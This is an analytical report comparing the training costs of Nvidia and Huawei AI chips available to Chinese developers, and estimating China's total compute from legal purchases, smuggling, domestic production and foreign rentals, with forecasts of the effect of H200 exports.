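These estimates use the chips' rated speeds, at which an Ascend 910C should deliver 76% of an H100's performance. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who concluded that it delivers 60%. He does not say what kind of work they measured, so the figure may not apply to a large training run. If it does, matching one B300 takes 3.75 Ascends, and an Ascend cluster costs 1.87 times as much as an equivalent B300 cluster. A legal H200 cluster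 would then be 27% cheaper than the Ascend cluster, compared with 8% cheaper at rated speeds.

The 910C's speed on paper is uncertain because it assumes the chip runs twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones. If training is no faster in 8-bit formats, the 910C cluster costs about 3.0 times as much as B300s running in FP8. This uncertainty doesn't affect developers who train in 16 bits on either chip.

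Rents inside China are a useful check because they come from people with chips to let. In September 2026, SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* listed monthly rents of 87,000 yuan for an H100 server, 69,000 for an H800 server and 66,000 for an Ascend 910C server. At the chips' rated speeds, renting enough 910C capacity to match one H100 server would also cost 87,000 yuan a month. If the 910C runs at 60% of the H100's speed, it would cost 110,000. The 910C cluster's owner was evidently asking for a rent in line with its rated speed, though this was the first such quote SMM had collected and may not reflect what tenants paid.

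The H800 is the cheapest chip on that list for training speed, since it calculates as fast as an H100 and rents for 21% less. Nvidia stopped selling it in 2023, so developers can only rent or buy units already in China. H200 servers rented for about 134,000 yuan in the same month, more than the 910C costs even at 60% performance, so a developer who wanted only training speed had no reason to rent an H200 in China.

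Rental prices don't include the cost of failed training runs. The Ascend 910C's software makes failure more likely, and DeepSeek abandoned one attempt to train on Ascend chips. A developer that loses two months to crashes still pays for the chips and electricity, though the delay may do more harm than the expense.

### The Ascend 950

Huawei's newer Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory and went into mass production in early 2026, while the 950DT has faster memory and was due in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI estimates that both perform about 1,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, half the speed of an H100. A developer needs 4.5 of them to replace one B300.

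On these specifications, the 950 is slower than the 910C, as McGuire pointed out from Huawei's roadmap. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller pieces of silicon because its Chinese manufacturer can make more of them without defects. The sources in BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026) instead said the 950 has slightly more computing power than the 910C. They may have been counting 4-bit operations, which the 950 supports and performs at twice its FP8 speed.

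Epoch AI assumed the 950DT would cost around $20,000, which would put a cluster at 2.4. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,300. That price raises the total to 3.2 and makes the 950DT, Huawei's best training chip, a much worse buy than its predecessor. A Bloomberg source cited in *Huawei-Aktie* said the price was on par with that of Nvidia's B200, which is 4.5 times as fast in FP8. DeepSeek still planned to install at least 160,000 of the Huawei chips.

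The 950PR costs about a third as much. Its price was around 50,000 yuan at launch and had passed 80,000 by September, for a total of 1.8 at first and 2.0 later. Huawei designed it for the prefill stage of inference, but computing speed limits prefill much as it limits training. The 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s per petaFLOP/s is also close to the B300's 1.8. On paper, a developer short of money might do better to train on this cheaper version.

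If training moves to FP4, the H200 will lose its speed advantage over Huawei's 950, because the 950 in FP4 matches the H200 in FP8. A legal H200 cluster would then cost 4.1 times as much as a B300 cluster, and a 950PR cluster about 3.1 times as much. FP4 training on the 950 is a distant prospect, because developers would have to make it work on Huawei's software, and as of late 2025 no one was known to do it at scale even on Nvidia's.

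### The H20 and older Nvidia chips

Legal H200s save a developer far more against the H20 than against Ascends. Replacing one B300 takes 15 H20s. At the $11,500 per chip that the Institute for Progress used, the cluster costs about 6.5 times as much as a B300 cluster, and nearly half of that is networking. (The energy part assumes that an H20 server draws as much power as an A100 server.)

Prices in China were higher. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, citing Reuters, gave 1.2 million yuan for a module of eight H20s and 1.5 million for a module of eight H200s. The H200 module therefore cost 25% more and was 6.7 times as fast. With H20 modules at 1.2 million yuan, an H20 cluster comes to 8.0.

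A developer with other options would not pretrain on H20s at those prices. It might use them to generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, where their memory bandwidth matters more. Chinese regulators had barred new imports anyway, so for most developers the realistic alternative was the H20s they already owned.

The Institute for Progress supplied rents, power and speeds for older chips. Its inputs give about 3.0 for a cluster of A100s, which came out in 2020, and 10.0 for a cluster of V100s, an even older chip that needs no licence for China. The V100's problem is mostly networking, since matching one B300 server takes 36 V100 servers.

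The A100 figure of 3.0 is probably too low. The institute lists 5 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit format for eight A100s. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, which makes 5 petaFLOP/s the speed of eight A100s in an 8-bit format. In 16-bit format, they should run at about half that speed. The A100 cluster then costs 6.1 times as much as one of B300s running in FP8. The 3.0 figure is right if the American developer also trains in 16-bit format, as most still did in 2025.

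### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips usually cost more than the manufacturer charges, though the mark-up varies a lot. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. It lists one case in which chips worth $180 million resold for $230 million, a mark-up of 28%, and another in which chips worth about $50 million resold for $103 million.

In early 2026 a smuggled H200 server cost around $330,000, which was 50% above Nvidia's list price for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. At that price an H200 cluster costs 1.54. The mark-up applies only to the servers, and the rest of the cluster costs the same as before, so the total is just 13% above the legal one. (The list price may cover only the eight-chip module. If it covers a whole server, the legal cluster costs about 1.2 and the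 gap is wider.)

Smuggled Blackwell chips were even cheaper. In late 2025 a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan (some $570,000) in China, compared with around $500,000 in America. At those prices, a cluster of them would have cost 10% more than an American one. A developer willing to break American rules and able to find enough servers could have bought Blackwells for less than the H200s that Washington was about to approve.

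Prices then rose sharply. The Standard reported 7 million yuan for a B300 server in April 2026, after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over alleged smuggling. By late November resellers were asking around 22 million yuan, or $3 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. At that price, a cluster costs 4.2 times as much as in the United States, assuming an American server price of $550,000, the figure other reports were still using. The same article gives American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which would lower the multiple to between 2.1 and 3.1.

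H200 server prices rose similarly, from 2.1 to 2.2 million yuan in the last quarter of 2025 to about 5.75 million in mid-September 2026, according to SMM's *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that sellers were asking for more than 6 million by the end of October. That puts an H200 cluster at 3.2, more than twice the cost of a legal one.

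Scaling such prices up to a frontier cluster is a bit unrealistic. The largest batch in SMM's September survey was 256 H200 servers, equivalent to about 114 B300 servers. Matching a cluster of 10,000 B300 chips would take around 2,800 H200 servers, and a buyer looking for that many would drive the price up further.

Smuggled chips also come without Nvidia's service or support. If a tenth of the servers are idle awaiting repairs, each useful operation costs 11% more. Some large companies avoid owning smuggled chips at any price because they fear American sanctions.

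The mark-ups are good evidence that Chinese companies badly want Nvidia chips. Even A100 servers roughly tripled in price between late 2025 and mid-2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Supply was shrinking at the time, and buyers paid more rather than switch to Ascends.

It is less clear that they wanted the chips for training. The Standard's sources described companies looking for the cheapest way to run inference, meaning to generate tokens. The H200's large rent premium over the H100 in China also suggests demand for inference. Developers who want the chips for training have to outbid companies that earn money from their models' answers.

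### Blackwell chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips in Southeast Asian data centres without bringing any hardware into China. The prices Chinese AI developers paid are not public. If the data centres charged the American rate, a Chinese developer had the same costs as an American competitor that rents, and renting H200s would not have saved it money. At the Institute for Progress' prices, rented H200s would have been cheaper only if the data centres charged over 23% more than the American rate.

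Rents rose so much in 2026 that buying H200s would become cheaper than renting B300s after about 2.1 years, compared with 2.9 years at the institute's rents from December 2025. Renting a B300 in the United States cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to Freedom Bunker. That is about $504,000 a year for an eight-chip server, nearly the $550,000 it costs to buy one. The H200s needed to replace that server cost about $1.06 million to buy and run, including networking and electricity.

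Renting Blackwells abroad is cheaper for a developer that needs the computing power for a year or two, but buying legal H200s is cheaper for one that will keep them busy for four years. The purchase figure excludes the building and staff, which rent normally covers, so the true break-even point is somewhat later. Buying is also a risk because the developer will still own the Hopper cluster in 2029, when Hopper chips may no longer be used for training.

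This option became much harder to use on 19 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that an American rule then began requiring data centres to get government approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips. Freedom Bunker relays reports that some multi-year rents outside China fell by 30 to 40% within weeks, while B300 rents inside China rose by nearly 10%. Not everyone saw an oversupply, and the falls seem concentrated in Southeast Asia, but they suggest that Chinese tenants had been an important part of the market there.

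### The costs side by side

The prices and rents in the table come from the named sources. The chip ratios and cluster costs are arithmetic.

| Hardware | Price or rent used | Chips per B300 | Cluster cost (B300 cluster = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 rented abroad | American rent, assumed | 1 | 1.0 (rent against rent) |
| B300, smuggled, late 2025 | 4 million yuan per server (The Standard) | 1 | 1.03 (1.10 at the American price of the time) |
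| **H200, legal** | **$27,000 per chip (NDTV Profit)** | **2.25** | **1.37** |
| Ascend 910C, paper speed | 110,000 yuan per chip (Mint) | 3.0 | 1.48 |
| H200, smuggled, early 2026 | $330,000 per server (Tom's Hardware) | 2.25 | 1.54 |
| Ascend 910C, 60% of an H100 | 110,000 yuan per chip (Mint) | 3.75 | 1.87 |
| Ascend 950PR | 80,000 yuan per chip (Mint) | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| H200, unofficial market, October 2026 | 6 million yuan per server (CNA) | 2.25 | 3.2 |
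| Ascend 950DT | 250,000 yuan per chip (Mint) | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| B300, smuggled, November 2026 | $3 million per server (Freedom Bunker) | 1 | 2.1–4.2 |
| A100 | $11.00 per server-hour (Institute for Progress) | 7.2–14.4 | 3.0–6.1 |
| H20 | $11,500 per chip (Institute for Progress) to 1.2 million yuan per module (ServerNews) | 15.2 | 6.5–8.0 |
| V100 | $3.76 per server-hour (Institute for Progress) | 36 | 10.0 |

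For the same money, a developer gets 8% more training speed from legal H200s than from 910Cs at their on-paper speeds, and 37% more if the 910C performs at 60% of an H100 in practice. Either gain would be useful, but neither would transform a training programme. The results also depend heavily on the assumed cost of networking. If networking cost half as much per chip for both, the H200 cluster would cost 1.15 and the 910C cluster 1.20 at on-paper speeds, narrowing the gap from 8% to 4%.

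A large effect would therefore have to come from the number of chips and how reliably they work. Chinese developers seem to have been short of chips more than of money. In September 2026, SMM described a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server, 18% above the top of the usual range, and found nothing to rent. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint. A company in that position would buy H200s even if they cost as much as Ascends or more, and would use both.

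The saving also depends on which other ways to get computing power Washington allows. When Chinese developers could rent Blackwells abroad, a legal H200 saved them little or nothing on a short project. After 19 November, a developer who could not get approval for a large foreign cluster had to use Ascends at 1.5 to 1.9, or buy Nvidia servers on an unofficial market at several times the official price.

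## How much computing power China has, and from where

The effect of H200 exports depends partly on how much computing power Chinese developers already have. No reliable total exists because smugglers and their customers keep their deals secret, cloud companies don't say who rents from them, and Chinese chipmakers publish only partial sales figures. Estimates published in 2026 range from 2.8 to 4.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e), including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. For comparison, Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

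### A count by source

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated how much computing power China gets through each of four channels and added up the results.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Epoch AI's sales data |
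| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | simulation |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Epoch AI's data, company reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

H20s make up almost half of the computing power China has bought legally. China bought about 1.5 million of them, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s in computing power. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, they equal about 1.8 million H100s (our calculation). The other large legal purchase was 116,000 H800s.

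Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the domestic total, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip company T-Head comes next with about 70,000 H100e, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. These figures use the chips' rated speeds.

The range for the total is too wide because its lower limit is the sum of the four low ends and its upper limit is the sum of the four high ends. The total would reach either limit only if the estimate for every channel had an extreme error in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million. Zakaria himself was confident only that the total was right to within an order of magnitude.

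### The estimate from demand

A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked backwards from what Chinese companies use their chips for. The two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished, and Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million. His calculation goes like this:

1. Chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Inference chips sit idle at night and between requests. If they work 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them.
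2. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added half for suspected under-reporting, and scaled up to all Chinese developers and their failed experiments. If each chip is available for 2,336 hours a year, training needs about 128,000 chips.
3. Together that makes about 558,000. Corvino assumed that this was 20% of everything China has bought, since many chips are in transit, in half-finished data centres or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

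Corvino's estimate agrees with the middle of ChinaTalk's supply range because of the percentage he chose in the last step. He used 20%, based on conversations and the range other people use, but considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible. A figure of 10% would put the total at 5.6 million, and 30% would put it at 1.9 million. Those totals span almost all of ChinaTalk's range, so his estimate does little to confirm the middle of it.

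The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but he divides 558,000 chips by it, and that figure already includes idle chips. Only about 271,000 of them are working at any moment, averaged over the year, with 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training. Dividing 271,000 by 0.2 gives 1.4 million, half the supply count.

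If the supply count and the workload estimates were both right, about 90% of China's chips would be idle at any moment. That is hard to believe when customers offering above the usual rent still can't find H100 servers. Corvino probably missed some workloads (he was least sure about surveillance and military use), or the supply count includes many chips that are broken, obsolete or not yet installed. His figure of 558,000 is more useful as a rough minimum.

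Less than a quarter of that minimum is for training. Corvino noted that training needs the best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, so China could have enough computing power for inference but too little to train frontier models.

### Owners, officials and a newer total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower share, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. The estimate counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, so it leaves out the smaller Chinese makers. It also excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

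Adding up the same categories in ChinaTalk's count gives 1.16 million, or nearly 6%. ChinaTalk took most of these numbers from Epoch AI, so the two counts are effectively one estimate. These categories are the most certain part of the total. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, and that the five largest US cloud companies own over 70% of the world's stock.

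Chinese officials publish their own totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 EFLOPS (788 million trillion operations per second) in FP16 for June 2025. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second in that format, so the total is equivalent to roughly 800,000 H100e.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put the country's total at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure is also FP16, it corresponds to 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China. However, the official total would have had to double in six months, and the market research firm IDC was expecting only 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of the year. Officials may have changed what they count.

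In the newest estimate, from October 2026, the Institute for Progress put China's access at 4.6 million H100e and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 1 million of the 4.6 million was rented from foreign clouds, the same as in ChinaTalk's count, which leaves 3.6 million inside China, twice ChinaTalk's figure from April. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would explain only about half of the increase, so the institute probably also used higher estimates of smuggling or of other Chinese chips.

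Even 4.6 million is a small share of a fast-growing total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the world had at the start of the year. With those chips added to the world total, China would have access to roughly a tenth of the world's computing power at the end of 2026. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

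### Smuggled chips

Smuggling became important in 2024, after the United States had ended sales of the H800. The first widely used estimate came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000. ChinaTalk's count builds on theirs. In April 2026, Epoch AI used the most thorough model so far and estimated that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

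Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling in two ways. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain somewhere, and it usually passes through a reseller in China, so investigators can look for it at either point.

The diversion estimate starts from allegations in court cases and press investigations that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that computing power. In an indictment, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, but they explicitly place only $510 million worth in China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went.

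Epoch AI lowers the number of chips in these allegations, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that becomes public. Its central guess for that share is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for 10% to 80%. For example, if 150,000 H100e were left after the first step, a 25% detection rate would imply 600,000 in total. Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000.

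Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found dozens of dealers in 2024, and the model uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year. Each dealer could sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips go through these dealers, and scaled up the total to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, and the range reaches 2.3 million.

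To combine the two, the simulation repeatedly draws one number from each distribution and averages the pair, with more weight on diversion. The median of the averages is 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 even though the weighting slightly favors the lower figure. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and a draw from either tail raises the average much more than a low draw can reduce it.

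Averaging also narrows the range, because the two draws are rarely both very low or both very high. The narrower range would be justified if the two estimates were independent measurements of the same quantity, but they partly overlap, because some of the chips that the Financial Times saw on sale in China may be the same ones that Supermicro's employees are accused of diverting. If only one method is right and nobody knows which, the range should be about 200,000 to 2 million.

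Epoch AI's total is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with the computing power of over two H100s. Single events can also change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges.

By Epoch AI's figures, about 280,000 of the smuggled chips were Hopper-class. Adding the H800s that China bought legally brings the total to about 400,000 Hopper-class chips at the end of 2025. Legal sales of 100,000 H200s would increase that number by a quarter but add only 5.5% to the total computing power that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

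### Why Huawei can't make more

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it supply the data. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically, which is difficult. A chipmaker that runs out of either part can't finish a chip.

Huawei's logic dies increasingly come from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Its yield, the share of dies that work, is also lower.

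Large dies make the yield problem worse, because one defect can ruin a whole die. Huawei can therefore gain from the smaller dies in its newer Ascend 950, which are 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 in the Ascend 910C. If a wafer had an average of one defect per 500 square millimetres, for example, about 45% of the 950's dies would have no defect, compared with about 26% of the 910C's.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025) argued that the supply of logic dies would soon stop limiting Huawei's production of Ascend chips. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough to last through 2025, and by then SMIC would have enough capacity to take over. The report calculated that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies with at most 20,000 wafers a month, out of an advanced capacity of 45,000 a month at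 the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

They were much more pessimistic about memory. China had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. Samsung delivered 7 million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. Once the stockpile ran out, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main memory maker, which they expected to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could have made over 5 million chips with unlimited HBM.

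A year later, Epoch AI expected Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, five times as many as CXMT's output would have allowed in the SemiAnalysis forecast. The breakdown by type of memory explains the difference:

| Ascend chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
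| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The number of chips with Chinese HBM is almost what Patel and colleagues predicted. Huawei reached the higher total by using up its foreign stockpile and designing a chip that needs no HBM. Patel and colleagues mentioned slower memory as an option but considered it unsuitable for leading language models that rely on reinforcement learning, or for large-scale inference.

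Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Nvidia is producing about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The 950DTs with Chinese HBM account for only about 120,000 H100e, so 120,000 legal H200s would match a full year's output of the Ascends that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM.

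Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM after that, it would produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. CXMT is expanding quickly, and Nvidia's lead in usable HBM should shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's chips are also getting faster, and in 2028 they will have nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026.

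These forecasts depend on how quickly CXMT learns to make HBM, which outsiders cannot know well. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e a year in 2030. That would transform China's position, but only four years after the H200 sales began. Huawei cannot yet meet Chinese demand, and in September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad for that reason, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

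### Horinger

The chips for a large training run normally have to be in one place or very close together, so the size of China's largest data centres matters as well as the national total. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of one of them, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) give a shorter version of the study in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

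Outsiders can't see the chips, so Epoch AI estimated their number from satellite images of the cooling equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the number and size of the cooling units show how much heat a building can remove, and that nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI worked out the power supply from the cooling capacity and then the number of chips, using Huawei's sales to judge which chip models were available when each building opened.

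Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (H100e), with a power capacity of 170 megawatts and a cost of $6.4 billion. As a check, Epoch AI examined the site's electrical substation, which can supply 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, which can supply 230. Both are consistent with the estimate of 286 megawatts for the site's four buildings if they were full. Three of the buildings are operating. The calculation assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, so the number of chips could be off by a fair amount even if the power estimate is right.

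Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the data centre in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest by that measure. It has 18% of Colossus 2's electrical power, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists as 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 therefore gets about 2.6 times as much computing power from each watt.

In August 2026, Horinger was about as large as the world's largest AI data centre had been two years earlier, judging by Epoch AI's record of the largest sites. The size of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have only 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

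Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus larger than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. It has about 123,000 H100e, also on Ascend 910Cs, which ByteDance may own and use. It has been that large since December 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 388,000 H100e in the second half of 2027. VNET, which runs the campus, says it handles requests related to training. If this is correct, at least one Chinese developer can train on a cluster as large as the biggest American one of late 2024, without any Nvidia chips.

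### Chips rented abroad

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies get more computing power from foreign data centres than from any other channel, including many Blackwells that they can't legally buy. They make these deals openly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese cloud company in December 2025 to use 15,000 B200s, or about 34,000 H100e. Much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand will go to Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. Such deals were legal when Carnegie wrote in May 2026, six months before the American rule on foreign data centres.

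ChinaTalk started from known projects, the largest being a cluster Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The multiplier is a guess, and the four large American cloud companies declined to say how much they rent to Chinese customers.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) instead estimates a lower limit of 670,000 H100e and an upper limit of 9 million. The lower limit adds up the deals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper limit starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Removing Chinese buyers and companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million, removing what American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller owners reduces that to 9 million.

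The 9 million figure covers everything available to rent, so China could be using that much only if no one else rented any. King thinks the real number is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate. Unreported deals must exist, so ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million is consistent with King's lower limit. On either estimate, Chinese companies rent more than half as much computing power as they have at home.

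The delay in sending data over long distances probably doesn't stop Chinese developers from using rented chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suggested it might. During training, the chips exchange data almost entirely with other chips in the same data centre. The developer sends code and training data at the start and collects the model at the end, so a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more serious obstacle than the delay.

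A month before the new American rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented computing power would grow to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. If the rule works, part of that growth won't happen, and legal H200s would replace computing power that Chinese developers had been getting from better chips.

### Electricity

American developers often have to wait for electricity, but Chinese ones mostly don't. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly warned about China's energy infrastructure and how fast it builds data centres, according to TechRadar's *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'*. Huang wants to sell chips in China, which gives him a reason to make the country look strong. But Cottier and Bye, who have no such interest, also describe China's energy as abundant.

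China needs the extra power because its chips are less efficient. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, all the computing power that ChinaTalk counts inside China would need about 3.8 gigawatts, less than five times San Diego's average consumption. That is not much for a country of China's size, and the real figure would be lower because some of the computing power comes from more efficient Nvidia chips.

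Local governments are planning for far more chips than China now has. Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI computing power in May 2026, about 17% of the national total, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). Projects already running there accounted for only 7.46% of the planned investment. Trivium thought the plans did not assume access to Nvidia chips, so Huawei and its competitors would have to supply them.

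Abundant electricity makes H200s more attractive in China than in the United States, because an H200 cluster's higher power use matters much less to a developer in Inner Mongolia than to an American one who can't get a larger grid connection. But electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek is planning a site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At Horinger's efficiency, the site would hold just under half a million H100e, less than half of what Colossus 2 already has with about the same power. Supplying that much computing power with 910Cs would take roughly 620,000 chips.

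## Forecasts of what Hopper exports would add

Most forecasts of what H200 sales would do for China were made in the four months after Trump's December announcement, when nobody knew how many chips Washington would license or Beijing would let in. Forecasters assumed sales of between a few hundred thousand and three million chips. These volumes are easy to compare because an H200 counts as one H100e, but the percentages are harder to compare because the baselines differ.

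### Sales without a cap

The Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast how the United States and China would split the computing power produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, it would get 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. IFP gives the low end as 1.2 in its summary but 1.3 in the body text, and does not explain the difference.

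Part of the spread comes from number formats. The institute measured computing power in B300s running in FP8, and counted each B300 as three if its owner could use FP4. It expected 63% of new American computing power to come from Nvidia chips with FP4, and counted another 7% for Google's chips, which have a 4-bit format for inference. Tripling that 70% multiplies the American total by 2.4 (0.3 + 3 × 0.7), close to the ratio of 49 to 21.

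Unlimited sales would cut the American lead from 21 times to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in FP8, and from 49 times to between 2.1 and 6.7 times in FP4. The figure within each range depends on how many H200s China buys and whether making them uses up capacity for American chips. The institute assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have on the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip that Trump refused to license, and get 70% as much computing power for the money. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, put the institute's estimate of unrestricted demand at more than two million chips over a year.

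The figure of 49 is out of date because the institute assumed that Huawei's chips could not calculate in 4-bit formats. The Ascend 950 can, at twice its FP8 speed. Given Epoch AI's production estimates, this raises Huawei's 2026 output in FP4 by about 60% and lowers the figure to about 30 (arithmetic).

The fall from 21 to 4 is also not all due to exports. The 21 assumes no smuggling, whereas the scenarios with H200 sales include some smuggled Blackwells. The FP4 results give a rough estimate of how much the smuggling matters. Moving to FP4 raises American computing power 2.3 times, but the lead after exports only 1.7 times, from 4.0 to 6.7. Smuggled Blackwells are the only Chinese chips in these scenarios that get faster in FP4, so they would have to supply about a fifth of China's new computing power to explain the difference. Smuggling on that scale would by itself cut the lead from 21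 to about 10, and H200 sales would then cut it from 10 to 4 (arithmetic, assuming that American supply stays the same). Phillips-Robins likewise gave a starting lead of more than 10 times, though he described it as a lead in installed computing power, whereas the institute counted one year's production.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed sales volumes instead of a budget, with Nvidia selling China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He noted that three million H200s would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026, whereas China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls.

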